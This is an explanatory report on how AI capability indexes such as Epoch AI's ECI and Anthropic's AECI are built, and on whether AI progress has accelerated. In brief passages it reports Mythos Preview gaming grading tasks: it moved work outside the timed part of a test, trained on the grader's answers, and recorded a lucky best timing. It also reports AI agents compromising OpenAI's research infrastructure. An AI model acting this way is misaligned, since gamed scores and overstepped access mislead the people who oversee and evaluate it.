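On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index, according to *Alexander Barry*, its page on the work of the statistician who leads the project. The page lists two benefits: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly.

The formula and the anchors are the same as before. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. The result is a distribution instead of one best value. Epoch AI starts with wide, flat ranges for capability and difficulty. For steepness, Epoch AI also estimates from the scores how much benchmarks typically differ, which makes an extreme value less likely for a benchmark with little data. Each benchmark has its own noise level. The calculation doesn't use release dates, company names or computing power, so an upward trend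 isn't built in.

A standard run draws 4,000 complete sets of values that fit the scores. A model's ECI is its average over these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Since every set contains all the models, the share of sets in which one model is ahead of another estimates the probability that it is more capable. The models' separate intervals can't give that probability, because it also depends on whether the errors in their scores tend to move together. In the older data, for example, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), but we can't tell from these figures alone how likely it is that Fable 5 was really ahead.

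Subtracting a score published before the change from one published after it can mislead, even though the scores look alike. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on 16 September. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave the same model 169 on 11 November, a week after the change. New benchmark results may account for some of those three points. The stretching of the scale could also have produced all three, since lowering GPT-5 by a point and a half relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would stretch it enough.

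Even under the older method, scores changed whenever Epoch AI refitted the index. In data through December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had 153.1 and GPT-5.2 had 153.3. A measurement of growth should therefore take every score from a single version of the index.

### The trend since 2023

The slopes of 14 and 6 points a year come from applying the older method to scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. That method used separate frontiers, across all developers, for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) counted as non-reasoning, except for seven listed models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Every later model counted as reasoning.

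The reasoning frontier has stayed close to a straight line, with all 13 record-setting models within about two points of it. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor | 150.1 |
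| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 158.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 162.0 |

The non-reasoning frontier fits a single line less well. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later Claude 3 Opus set the next record with 126.5. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the frontier rose 7.6 points, or about 11 points a year. The figure of 6 points a year averages the nearly flat year with these faster eight months. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the flat year may be partly due to an error in its score. But non-reasoning models were apparently already improving faster than 6 points a year when the first reasoning models came out.

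In the summer of 2026 the frontier fell below the trend line. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5, but no model had beaten Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, which brought the frontier back to the trend line. *The Epoch Brief* then reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. A few days later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it.

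The September trend had predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174 for the next record. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, but it was scored on the new version of the index. If the revision raised its score by three points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the old version, well inside the range.

### Why an earlier estimate was different

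In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier rose 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year (13 to 18) after that. The first reasoning models came out five months after April 2024, so they can't have caused a change on that exact date, but the interval for the breakpoint is wide, from March 2023 to August 2024.

Part of the difference comes from the shape of the fit. The earlier analysis used one frontier for all models, with two line segments that had to meet at the breakpoint. The later one used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Connected segments can only cover such a gap by starting to climb sooner or climbing more steeply.

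The earlier analysis also started in December 2021, when DeepMind's Gopher led with 104.0. GPT-4 reached 125.8 fifteen months later, a rise of about 17 points a year. The earlier analysis's figure of 8.3 points averages that steep rise with the flat year that followed, whereas the later analysis starts with GPT-4 and leaves out the steep rise. On these figures, the frontier rose about as fast in 2022 as it has since 2024. The oldest scores are very uncertain, though, with an interval of 82 to 110 for Gopher. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't change its conclusions substantially.

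One wrong date can also shift a breakpoint noticeably, because so few models set records. The earlier data had a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The later data separate the May version, which scores 127.2, from the September version, which scores 132.7. Most of the apparent jump in May 2024 therefore happened in September, close to the arrival of reasoning models.

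### Is every point worth the same?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Critics of such indexes object that the equal steps come from the choice of the logistic curve and aren't established by the data.

Wang and colleagues also describe a version of Rasch's model that replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. Under the logistic curve, raising a score from 95% to 99% takes 1.5 times as much added ability as raising it from 50% to 75%, while under the normal curve it takes almost the same amount. The curves nearly agree in the middle of the range. Raising a score from 75% to 90% takes as much added ability as raising it from 50% to 75% under the logistic curve, and 0.9 times as much under the normal curve. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall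 between 10% and 90%, so each model has some results in the range where the choice of curve matters little.

A deeper version of the objection doesn't depend on the tails. Let K = e^C and L = e^D. The formula then becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + L^α)

Using K as the measure of capability predicts exactly the same scores, but the frontier then grows exponentially instead of in a straight line. Benchmark results therefore can't show which of the two is the true measure. METR's chart corresponds to K, since it reports the time horizon rather than its logarithm. When the ECI came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, almost the same as METR's 131 days for models since 2023. The conversion is only loose for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150.0, but METR measured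 their horizons at 214 and 320 minutes.

Switching between C and K doesn't affect the claim that progress sped up, as long as one compares growth rates in K, but stretching the scale unevenly would. The non-reasoning frontier runs from 126 to 138 and the reasoning frontier from 137 to 162, so their slopes are measured on almost entirely separate parts of the scale. If a point above 137 represented less than half as much improvement as a point below it, the difference between the slopes of 14 and 6 would disappear.

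A benchmark that covers both parts would help to settle this. WeirdML does, since its expected scores rise from 20% to 80% as ECI rises from about 128 to 163. It is also the only measure on which Epoch AI found no speed-up, which gives the objection some support, although WeirdML's restrictive test conditions could also explain this. The time horizon, which is measured in human working time, did speed up, which is some evidence against the objection.

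The principled case for the logistic scale comes from Rasch's model, in which one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that this property gives the Rasch model special status as a measurement model, because comparisons between test takers don't depend on which questions they answered. The ECI has this property only within a benchmark. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI, but by 2.2 on WeirdML.

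The chapter also explains that in AI evaluation, researchers can test some of the assumptions behind equal steps, because they can observe probabilities of success. If ability and difficulty combine by subtraction, those probabilities must follow certain patterns. Even if they do, the choice of curve remains open, and ability might have more than one dimension.

### Benchmarks that suit the models of their day

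Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, so the choice of tests depends partly on what current models can do. Older benchmarks in the index, such as HellaSwag and TriviaQA, test everyday reasoning and general knowledge. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools, which developers have also trained reasoning models to do. If the tests shifted towards the models' strengths around 2024, the top scores on the index could have started rising faster without general ability growing any faster.

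The mix of benchmarks affects rankings. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general index. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Epoch AI has found that most generations of Claude do better on software, and worse on mathematics, than expected from their general scores. Adding software benchmarks would therefore tend to favour Anthropic's models. This matters when a company builds its own version of the index, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

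One way to check the ECI is to build another index from different tests. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) fitted an item response model to 40 sets of test results from Artificial Analysis, a separate benchmarking company. They couldn't use the company's own index because its scale had changed several times, and the same models' scores before and after a change differed by median ratios of 0.56 to 0.88. For the 118 models that also had an ECI score, the two indices had a correlation of 0.95. Between March 2024 and October 2026, the frontier rose 1.24 standard deviations a year on their index and 1.16 on the ECI, a difference of about 7%.

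This is good evidence that the ECI's recent growth doesn't depend on Epoch AI's particular selection of benchmarks. It is weaker evidence against the other objections. Zhang and colleagues also put accuracy scores on a logistic scale, so their steps rest on the same kind of assumption. Their tests date from the same years and shifted in the same way, from general knowledge in 2024 towards tasks with tools by 2026. Their comparison starts in March 2024, so it can't confirm that growth was slower before then.

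They also compared both measures with what paying customers chose on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. At a given price, a model one standard deviation more capable on their index had about 6 times the market share, relative to the marketplace's unmatched models. On the ECI the figure was about 8 times, and the margins of error overlap. Buyers evidently value whatever these indexes measure, although the calculation assumes that each step up in capability has the same effect on demand.

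*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaced the index's single scale with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and an older style of question answering. It also placed groups of people on the scales, so that models' scores can be compared with human ability, which isn't possible when only two models anchor the scale. By the summer of 2026, AI models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and were reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average people but not experts. If that trend stays linear, they will pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028, but four of the ten runs settled on a different solution that shifts these dates by a few months to years.

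## How can an organisation measure the growth of its own models?

A company has more data on its own models than Epoch AI does, because it can include unreleased models and private tests. It also decides which results count, and those decisions change the growth rate it measures. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

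### Which models, and on which dates

Companies train models of several sizes, which improve at different rates. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress with different selections of models. A recent trend line mainly through the Opus models, Anthropic's largest family until Mythos, rose 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos models rose 27 to 29. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the Opus models were catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. If so, a trend through one family partly measures how fast a company transfers abilities from its largest model to smaller ones.

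Including internal models can introduce selection bias, because a company saves many versions of a model during training and could test them all. If it keeps only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high by chance. With a typical measurement error of 2 points, the best of five equally good versions scores about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of twenty about 3.7. A company that went from testing five versions to testing twenty would record about 1.4 points of growth on average, even if its models had not improved.

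The company also has to choose a date for each model: the end of training, the first use by staff, or the release. The choice affects the growth rate only if the gap between these dates changes from one model to the next. Suppose two models finish training a year apart and score 15 points apart, so the rate is 15 points a year by training date. If the company took five months to release the first and two to release the second, the releases are nine months apart and the rate by release date is 20 points a year. If the delay instead grew from two months to five, the rate by release date would be 12.

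Some models have no clear release date. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners. The date when staff first use a model is the most relevant one for judging whether AI is speeding up a company's research, since a model can't help researchers before they have it.

Safety measures can delay models whichever date a company uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, after it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If a pause like this lengthened the gap between two models from four months to four and a half, the measured growth rate would fall by 11%, even though the company's research methods were as productive as before.

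### Which tasks

Results from a handful of tasks are erratic. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists six results on automated AI research tasks for each of three successive models. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 on three of them, and Mythos Preview beat both on all six. Someone who had tracked only one of those three tasks would have concluded that Anthropic's models had got worse in early 2026.

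Some of these tasks have no maximum score, which avoids saturation but leaves open whether to measure gains in absolute or relative terms. In one, the model has to speed up the training of a language model. The average speed-up was 16.5-fold for Opus 4.5, 34-fold for Opus 4.6 and 51.9-fold for Mythos Preview. Progress looks steady in absolute terms, with gains of 17.5 and 17.9, but it looks slower in relative terms, because the first gain doubled the score and the second raised it by about half.

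Developers also use internal tests to decide what to improve next, so scores on those tests can rise faster than general ability. A company will tend to track the skills it is working on, even if it doesn't intend to flatter its results. dprkay raises the related possibility that benchmark makers respond to models, and developers to benchmarks, in a way that favours straight trend lines. A company can reduce the problem in its own tests by keeping some tasks away from the teams that train its models.

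### What each attempt may use

Changing the scaffold, the software around a model, can improve results more than changing the model. In another of Anthropic's tasks, models optimise a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one with forty hours, so the change of scaffold alone took Opus 4.6 from below the eight-hour mark to above the forty-hour mark. Mythos Preview made the kernel 399 times faster with the standard scaffold, which is about twice the speed-up Opus 4.6 achieved with that scaffold but slightly less than it achieved with the experimental one.

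Limits on time or computing power can hide progress if newer models would have used more than the limit allows and older ones would not. An outside partner tested Mythos Preview on automating AI research, and Anthropic says that a severe time limit restricted the number of experiments the model could run, so the results are a lower bound on what it could do. Testing an older model with a limit and a newer one without it makes the improvement look bigger than it is.

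An organisation could test every model with the same amount of computing power, which measures what its models can do with that amount, or test each model at the setting that suits it best, which measures the most its AI can do. Both measurements are useful, but switching from one to the other partway through a series creates a jump in the results.

The number of attempts also affects the result, especially if only the best one counts. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview, after finishing an optimisation task, ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a faster measurement. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded 7.473 as a new best. Anthropic lists this as a weakness of the model. An evaluator who reports the best of many runs can make the same mistake, and the error grows if newer models get more runs.

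### When the tests or the rules change

Anthropic found that its testing software had limited models to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, even when they could handle a million. It fixed the fault and retested Opus 4.6. If it had tested only Mythos Preview with the corrected software, part of the difference between the two models would have come from the fix. Anthropic also found that it had marked some successful answers as wrong on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Its corrected scores differ from those it published earlier.

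Re-running old models takes time and money, and some are no longer available. METR had this problem in its January revision of the time horizon and kept the old estimates for its earliest models. A company can at least save each model's full answers so it can correct a grading error later without running the model again.

A company also needs a rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats. Mythos Preview found two shortcuts that Anthropic hadn't seen before in these tests. In one, it moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. In the other, it found the answers the grader used and trained a forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded such runs. Suppose a model solves a task in 5 of 10 runs, fails in 2 and cheats in 3. Its success rate is 71% if the cheating runs are excluded, 50% if they count as failures, and 80% if the cheating goes undetected. If newer models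 cheat more often, the choice of rule affects the measured trend as well as each model's score.

### How Anthropic builds its index

By April 2026, recent models passed nearly all of Anthropic's research tasks, so the tasks were no longer much use for showing that a model fell short of the company's safety thresholds. Anthropic therefore began to measure how fast its models were improving, using an adapted copy of Epoch AI's code for the ECI. It reasoned that if capabilities in general weren't accelerating, AI couldn't be causing an acceleration.

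Anthropic combines its own test results with Epoch AI's public data and fits them on one scale, called the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The data cover about 300 models, mostly drawn from Epoch AI's dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which are internal to Anthropic. Like the ECI, the AECI works even if most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks.

Different settings of one model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, count as separate models in the fit. To calculate the trend, Anthropic uses each model's highest-scoring setting and, like Epoch AI, includes only models that set records. This follows the second of the two approaches to computing power above, so a new setting that lets a model think for longer can raise the trend.

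Only a few models and tests connect the public data to the internal data. Suppose the connection is two Claude models whose public results put them 10 points apart. If random error in those results had put them 12 points apart, the same differences on the internal tests would correspond to larger gaps in capability, and every other gap that depended on those tests would grow by 20%. The connection can also shift all the internal scores up or down together. An AECI of 155 therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a public ECI of 155, and neither does growth of 15 points a year on the two scales.

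For the same reason, outsiders can't place AECI scores on the public scale by adding a constant. Anthropic published the scores only as a chart, so outsiders also have to estimate them. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's blog post, extracted the values from the chart.

### The slope ratio

To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the frontier at a breakpoint and compares the slopes on either side. If the two lines have to meet at the breakpoint, the fit is

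score = a + b₁ · t, up to the breakpoint t*

score = a + b₁ · t* + b₂ · (t − t*), after it

slope ratio = b₂ / b₁

Here t is time, a is the score at the start, and b₁ and b₂ are the early and late slopes. If the ratio of the two slopes is 1, the pace did not change. An analyst could also fit the two lines separately, which allows the score to jump at the breakpoint.

Take a company whose record-setting models have these scores:

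| Month | 0 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |

With a breakpoint at month 16, the early slope is 20 points in 16 months, or 15 a year. The late slope is 20 points in 8 months, or 30 a year, so the ratio of late to early slope is 2. Stretching the whole scale by 20% would not change this ratio, but using a different mix of benchmarks can.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the late part of the trend is short. Suppose progress is steady at 15 points a year and the newest model scores 2.5 points too high by chance. If the late line runs from a breakpoint eight months earlier to this model, the error adds 3.75 points a year to the slope and the ratio is 1.25. If the breakpoint is only two months earlier, the error adds 15 points a year and the ratio is 2, so the rate of progress appears to have doubled when it has not changed.

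Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page summarising the method, lists the slopes used to calculate these ratios.

| Breakpoint | Early slope, points a year | Late slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
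| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The early slopes hardly differ, so nearly all the disagreement between the three ratios comes from the late slopes. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the only new model in the late part is Mythos Preview, which followed about two months later. The ratio of 4.28 is therefore the least reliable of the three. The other two ratios agree fairly well, but their late lines also end at Mythos Preview, so they aren't independent evidence of a lasting change.

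Anthropic ran two further tests. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio changed. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic says the first test confirmed the ratio's "relative stability", but reports in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The upward bend is therefore better established than its size.

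### How uncertain the scores are

Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are below Mythos Preview's level, so they give little information about its exact score. Adding harder tests could change that score considerably. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths.

The AECI's error bars address this only in part. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the bars contain the middle 95% of the results. Any two of these selections share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with independently chosen tests. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time gives a spread of half the usual standard error. The AECI isn't a simple average, but unless Anthropic corrected for this effect, the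 error bars are probably too narrow. They also can't account for kinds of work that none of the benchmarks cover.

An interval for each model's score doesn't give an interval for the slope ratio. The Bayesian version of the ECI, described in Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), offers a way to get one. A company using such a model could calculate the slope ratio for each set of values that fits the scores and report the range. Repeating this for several breakpoints would separate uncertainty about the scores from the effect of where the line bends.

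### OpenAI's index and its other measures

OpenAI also has its own index, the "OpenAI ECI". OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), groups its measures into the inputs to research, the process and the outputs. The index is one of three output measures, and the only one that concerns what the models can do. The other two, lines of code changed and research experiments, count what the research organisation does.

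The counts can give very different impressions. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) observes that the report's figures for code per contributor could suggest an eightfold gain in productivity, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI had warned in September that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relation to research progress is uncertain. A capability index avoids that problem but still has the difficulties of choosing models, dates and tests. Points on OpenAI's index also can't be compared with points on Anthropic's unless the two companies share enough tests to connect the scales.

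OpenAI has also published a simpler measure that doesn't depend on a collection of benchmarks. It tests how well a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, predicts a fixed set of data that it hasn't seen. The data come from OpenAI's own code. For N tokens, each with a probability pᵢ according to the model,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

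A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) analysed OpenAI's results for 13 base models trained since GPT-3.5. They fitted a two-piece line, as Anthropic does for the AECI, and left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

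This doesn't mean that OpenAI's AI is improving seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. On the public ECI, GPT-5.2 was about 27 points ahead. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the base model was finished, including training in step-by-step reasoning, and log-perplexity leaves out those gains. The early slope was therefore very low even though models improved a great deal, which raises the ratio.

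The measure also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a piece of code is 300 tokens long with the old tokenizer and 250 with the new one, and two models predict the whole piece equally well. A log-perplexity of 0.50 with the old tokenizer becomes 0.60 with the new one, because the same total is divided among fewer tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, which would flatten the early slope and exaggerate the later acceleration. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the fast decline since February 2026, which came long after it. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

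The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Keeping a test set private keeps its exact text out of training, but not necessarily similar text. If OpenAI's newer models were trained on more of the company's code, they would predict this data better without improving equally elsewhere. A second held-out set from a different source would show whether the steep decline is specific to OpenAI's code.

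OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers. Differences in tokenizers and training data make such comparisons difficult for now. Comparing models within one company is easier, and a fixed test set helps because new models and benchmarks don't change the old scores.

### What an organisation that only uses AI can copy

An organisation that can't calculate an index from hundreds of benchmarks, such as a law firm or a software company, can keep a fixed set of its own tasks and give them to each new model. The tasks should come from finished work with a known good answer and remain unpublished. For example, Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to develop gene therapies, has given 57 people a challenge to predict and design genetic sequences since 2018, and has never published the sequences. Anthropic gave a version to its models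 with a two-hour limit, a million tokens and eight attempts each, and Dyno marked the results by the same standard it used for people. Mythos Preview beat three-quarters of the human participants on average, but not the best of them.

To measure growth across its own models, an organisation has to test every model with the same instructions, tools, time limit, spending limit and number of attempts. The test should include some tasks that current models fail, or the scores will soon reach the maximum. The organisation also has to decide whether to hold the cost per task constant. If a new model costs three times as much per task, part of its higher score may come from the extra spending.

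Comparing models task by task gives a more precise result than comparing totals. Suppose an old model solves 40 of 80 tasks and a new one solves 52, an improvement of 15 percentage points. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 7.7 points. If the new model solved 16 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 4 that the old one solved, comparing them task by task reduces the standard error to about 5.3 points. Two models are enough to measure an improvement, but measuring a change in the pace of improvement requires at least three, and in practice several more.

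When the tasks become too easy, the organisation can add harder ones, but it should run several models on both the old and new sets before retiring the old one. The results from those models connect the two scales, as the shared results do in the AECI, and using more models makes the connection less subject to chance. It is best to do this before a provider withdraws its older models, because nobody can run them on the new tasks afterwards.

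## How can a lasting acceleration be told from a single jump?

In April 2026, eight record-setting Anthropic models lay close to a straight line on the company's index, the AECI, and a ninth, Claude Mythos Preview, lay well above it. That one result could mean that Anthropic had begun to improve its models faster, or that it had made one large gain and would then continue at the old pace. The two can be told apart only with later models, because the lead over the old line would keep growing in the first case and stay the same size in the second.

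### A line, a jump and a bend

Three formulas describe what may have happened. Here b is the old pace in points a year, and t* is the date of the change.

steady line: score = a + b · t

jump: score = a + b · t + J, after t*

change of slope: score = a + b · t + c · (t − t*), after t*

J is the size of the jump in points, and c is the number of extra points gained each year after a change of slope. A jump leaves the pace at b, so the true slope ratio is 1, while a change of slope raises the pace to b + c, which makes the ratio (b + c) / b.

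With only one model after t*, no statistical method can tell a jump from a change of slope using the scores alone, because both fit equally well. If that model is 6 points above the old line and came out three months after t*, a jump of 6 points explains it exactly, and so does a slope that is steeper by 24 points a year from t* onwards. It is also possible that the old line continued unchanged and the model's score is too high by chance.

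A slope ratio calculated from such data can still look impressive. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each scores 3 points more than the last, or 12 points a year. The first scores 100 and the eighth, in month 21, scores 121. The ninth, in month 24, scores 130 instead of 124, so it is six months ahead of schedule. If the late slope runs from the breakpoint to the newest model, then

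slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead) / (months since the breakpoint)

The table shows the ratio for three breakpoints and three possible scores of the ninth model.

| Breakpoint | Ninth model scores 127 | Scores 130 | Scores 133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months earlier | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 months earlier | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 months earlier | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

All of these ratios are compatible with a single jump followed by no change in the company's pace. The range of scores is also realistic, since Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 2.7 points below its score to 3.9 points above. An analyst who chooses the breakpoint after looking at the chart can get almost any ratio between 1.3 and 4.

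### What later models would show

Later releases can show which of the three cases is right, because each implies different scores. The last column assumes that the slope doubled in month 18, which would mean the eighth model scored 3 points too low by chance.

| Month | Steady line | One jump | Slope doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 124 | 130 | 130 |
| 27 | 127 | 133 | 136 |
| 30 | 130 | 136 | 142 |
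| 36 | 136 | 142 | 154 |

The gap between a jump and a doubled slope grows by one point a month. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.8, so the gap has to reach about 5.7 points to be clearly distinguishable from noise. This takes nearly six months of further releases.

A chance high score should be easier to spot, since the next model would score 127, below the record of 130. But analysts who count only record-setting models would leave that model out. The mistaken score would then stay on the chart as the frontier until another model beat it, some time after month 30, and the company would seem to have improved suddenly and then stalled.

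As new models come out, the slope ratio falls towards 1 after a single jump but settles above 1 after a lasting acceleration. For example, with the breakpoint fixed at month 21, a single jump of 6 points gives a ratio of 3 at first, 2 after six months and 1.5 after a year.

### A case with enough data

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, long enough ago to test properly for a lasting acceleration. A line with a bend always fits past scores at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters. Epoch AI avoided this problem in its study of four measures by using cross-validation, which judges each curve by how well it predicts later scores left out of the fit.

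Epoch AI compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line, followed by separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that could bend once. The other five speed up continuously: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on later ones. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring their errors again, until it had used all the data. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

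Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking of the curves depended on a single AI model, by dropping each observation in turn. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. It then repeated the whole analysis with only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in case the record-setting models gave a distorted picture, and the broad conclusions held.

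The pair of separate lines predicted best across the three measures that had sped up, while the single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2. The line for reasoning models starts higher than the other and climbs roughly two to three times as fast, so capability both jumped and began growing faster in 2024. Several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. Epoch AI therefore says it can't determine a precise growth rate, although the evidence that progress sped up is strong.

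Epoch AI drew the boundary between reasoning and non-reasoning models after the event, when it already knew that the distinction mattered, which gives the winning curve an advantage that no forecaster had at the time. Epoch AI also admits that the boundary isn't clean, because developers began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning during the same few months. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, so progress on other work may not have changed as much.

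The main lesson for judging a newer jump is that the same cause can produce both a jump and a faster trend. In late 2024, someone could have called o1 a one-off gain from a new technique. The technique did produce a jump, but progress was also faster in the years that followed.

### Was Mythos Preview the start of a faster trend?

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, a lead of roughly five months. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, was about 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

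A five-month lead from a single jump is enough to produce ratios of about the size that Anthropic published, even without a lasting change of pace. Mythos Preview came out about 2 months after Opus 4.6, 4.4 months after Opus 4.5 and 6.2 months after Sonnet 4.5. The formula for a single jump gives ratios of 3.6, 2.2 and 1.8 for those breakpoints, while Anthropic found 4.28, 1.86 and 2.00. They differ partly because the earlier models aren't exactly on the trend line and Anthropic had refitted the index in between.

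Whether the change lasts matters a great deal. If the time horizon's growth sped up by the same factor as the AECI's, METR's doubling time of 131 days would shrink to 70 days at a ratio of 1.86 and to 31 days at 4.28. Over a year, horizons would grow 36-fold at the lower ratio and about 3,900-fold at the higher one.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations, two of which imply that the faster pace would continue. AI models might be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that carry over to increasingly long tasks. Or AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could progress three times as fast, and each new model would then help build the next.

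The other two explanations imply a temporary gain. The score could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its competitors after lagging on the public index. Anthropic might also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests to Todd that it was about five times larger. A company can achieve some future progress early by making one very large model, but it can't make its models five times larger every few months. Todd found these temporary explanations the most plausible but could not exclude any of the four.

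A pure fluke is the least likely explanation. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, separate from Anthropic's index, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). That confirms a large gain in one field, but it can't show whether later models would improve as quickly.

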